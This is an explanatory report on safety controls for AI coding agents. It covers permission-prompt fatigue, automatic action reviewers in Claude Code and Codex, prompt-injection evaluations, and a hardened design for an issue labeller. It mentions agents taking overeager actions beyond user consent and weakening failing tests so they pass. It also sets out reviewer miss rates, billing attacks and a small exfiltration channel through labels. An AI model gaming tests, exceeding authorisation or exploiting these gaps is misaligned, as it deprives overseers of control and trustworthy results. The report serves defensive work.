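Many safety settings fall back on human approval. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

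An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the firm was measuring, and the command never ran.

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Tester and auto mode both blocked the command | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
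| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout a session, but testers blocked about 17% early on and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people ceasing to read them.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, and a developer might pay more attention when their own database is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is large, and the decline during a session is hard to explain by the setting alone.

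Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken the rules. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI automatically allowed every command that began with `python`. Since a Python program can do almost anything, that rule removes most of the protection.

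NVIDIA recommends fresh approval for every action that breaks the sandbox's default limits, because an attacker could later exploit a remembered approval. That reasoning is sound for a single action, but following the advice tends to create more prompts, and the experiment suggests that people's judgment gets worse as prompts accumulate. Both concerns can be met only if the sandbox already permits nearly all routine work, so that approval requests are rare.

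### Automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex can now have a second model review an action instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project normally skip this review, but most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through it.

Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer, and the text the agent has read, which might contain an attack. A separate program scans that text for injected instructions.

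The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks anything doubtful. If it blocks an action, the model examines the same material again with more reasoning. The second stage reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also lets through a larger share of dangerous ones. On 52 real actions that exceeded what a user had authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

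The 17% corresponds to about nine actions, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A more precise task description could prevent some of these errors.

Codex's Auto-review covers fewer actions because the sandbox handles the rest. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

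The companies report these error rates:

| Type of error | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager action allowed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Action from an attack allowed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Acceptable action blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | 0.9% of actions sent for review |

The figures don't show which reviewer is better, because each company used its own cases. The 0.7% covers only three categories of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although they considered many of the extra cases too minor to block. They also calculated the 0.9% by treating human approval as the correct answer. If users approve by habit, some of the denials counted as errors may have been right.

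Both reviewers have changed since these tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's reviewer with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The reviewer's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught.

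In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs compared the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer, so most of their advantage came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The tests used browser tools, not CI jobs, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

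Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

Researchers have found ways around both sandboxes and automatic approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, and the company's later announcement advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

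Scripts for unattended jobs may also need updating. In Anthropic's first account of auto mode, Claude Code terminated a headless run after repeated denials. It now continues, so a script written for the old behaviour could accept incomplete work.

### OpenAI's rules for its own use of Codex

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes how the company combines these controls for its own staff. Administrators set the main limits, and employees can't override them:

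- **Sandbox.** Codex may run in the `read-only` or `workspace-write` mode. Full access is not available.
- **Network.** Codex can reach expected sites, while the policy blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's cache instead of the live web.
- **Credentials.** The operating system's protected store holds Codex's login and tool-server credentials, and employees can sign in only through the company's workspace.
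- **Commands.** Common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, can run outside the sandbox without approval. The rules can block dangerous commands or require approval for them.
- **Records.** Logs include the user's request, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections.

Auto-review handles many requests to leave the sandbox. When security software on an employee's machine raises an alert, another AI agent reads the Codex logs and prepares an analysis for the security team. An ordinary system log might show that a process deleted a folder, while the Codex log can also show whether the user asked for the deletion.

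The central settings stop an employee who is tired of approval prompts from switching to full access, which the prompts themselves can't do. The command rules still need care, since a mistake in them lets a program run without the sandbox. OpenAI lets a user approve a type of action for the rest of a session, while NVIDIA recommends against remembering any approvals.

OpenAI doesn't report how often these controls fail or how much work they block. Its account covers developers' machines, so it applies only partly to CI. A pipeline can use the same fixed sandbox, network list and logs, but nobody is there to approve an unfamiliar site. The operator has to decide in advance whether to refuse the connection or trust an automatic reviewer.

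### Tests, human review, backups and spending limits

Tests catch faulty code that a sandbox would allow. They work best if the agent cannot change them, since an agent may otherwise make a failing test pass by weakening it. Even a thorough suite misses some faults, as happened with the Bun port, and tests seldom check for unwanted side effects.

Human review can catch a change that works but is unsuitable. Review takes time, though, and He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell as output grew. The approval experiment suggests using that time for a few consequential decisions, such as merging a change or releasing a version, instead of for individual commands. But the experiment tested single commands, so it doesn't show how many bad pull requests a reviewer would catch.

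Backups limit how long damage lasts. They protect against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete them and somebody has checked that they can be restored. A delay before permanent deletion, such as the one Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident, uses some storage but leaves time to undo a mistake.

Spending limits address the billing attack, one of the two attacks that still worked against GitInject's recommended defenses. Isbarov and colleagues suggest checking the size of a pull request before calling the model, although this also rejects some large legitimate ones. GitHub Agentic Workflows cuts off input longer than half a megabyte. That would not shorten the long pull request descriptions used in this attack, because GitHub already limits descriptions to 65,536 characters.

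A cap on total spending limits the bill whatever the cause, including an agent stuck in a loop. At $1.11 per attack, a daily cap of $20 would allow 18 full runs before the service stopped. Genuine contributions would then also go without review until the next day, so an attacker could cause an outage by using up the cap. A separate budget for outsiders would keep the agent available to maintainers.

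### A safer issue labeller

The labeller on the Codex repository has to read text from strangers, so no author filter can protect it without defeating its purpose. It already has a useful split between the job that runs Codex and the job that edits the issue. A safer version would tighten both:

| Part | Change | Failure it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | Daily spending cap for new issues | A stranger running up the bill |
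| Input | Only the title and body, cut at a fixed length | High cost per issue |
| Codex job | Read-only sandbox, no network for commands, no copy of the repository, no stored credentials and the model key behind a proxy | Theft of credentials and changes to files |
| Instructions | Label definitions in the workflow file on the main branch | A stranger's context file |
| Answer | At most three names from a fixed list | Free text reaching a later step |
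| Check | An ordinary script discards every other value | Labels with unintended effects |
| Writing job | Can edit issues but not code, and uses the issue number from GitHub's event data | Changes to other issues |

The maintainers should also pin the actions in both jobs and keep the agent's messages out of public logs. A release job in another workflow must not load files from a cache that the labelling job can write to, because such a cache was the likely attack route in the Cline incident.

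The fixed list should leave out any label that gives an issue special treatment. GitHub Next describes labels that maintainers use to mark an outsider's issue as trusted. If the labeller could apply one, an outsider might get their own text approved for an agent with more authority.

Restricting the answer also leaves very little room to leak information. With 20 permitted labels and at most three per issue, the number of possible answers is

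1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351

An answer can therefore carry log₂ 1,351 ≈ 10.4 bits, slightly more than a three-digit number. An attacker could open many issues and collect a little from each, so the job should still keep secrets out of the agent's reach.

These changes may make some labels less accurate, because without the repository Codex can't search the source code to find out which component a report concerns. A project that needs this search could provide a copy of the main branch without stored credentials.

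No test in the sources covers this exact design, and GitInject's countermeasure results exclude attacks through issues. The design removes the permissions that the more serious attacks need, but a stranger can still get the wrong label from the permitted list applied to an issue, for example by exaggerating a bug, which a sandbox cannot detect. If the maintainers sort their work by that label, the false report moves ahead of genuine ones until somebody reads it. The integrity filter could exclude reports from people with no history on the project, but first-time users often find real bugs, and a maintainer would then have to label their issues by hand.
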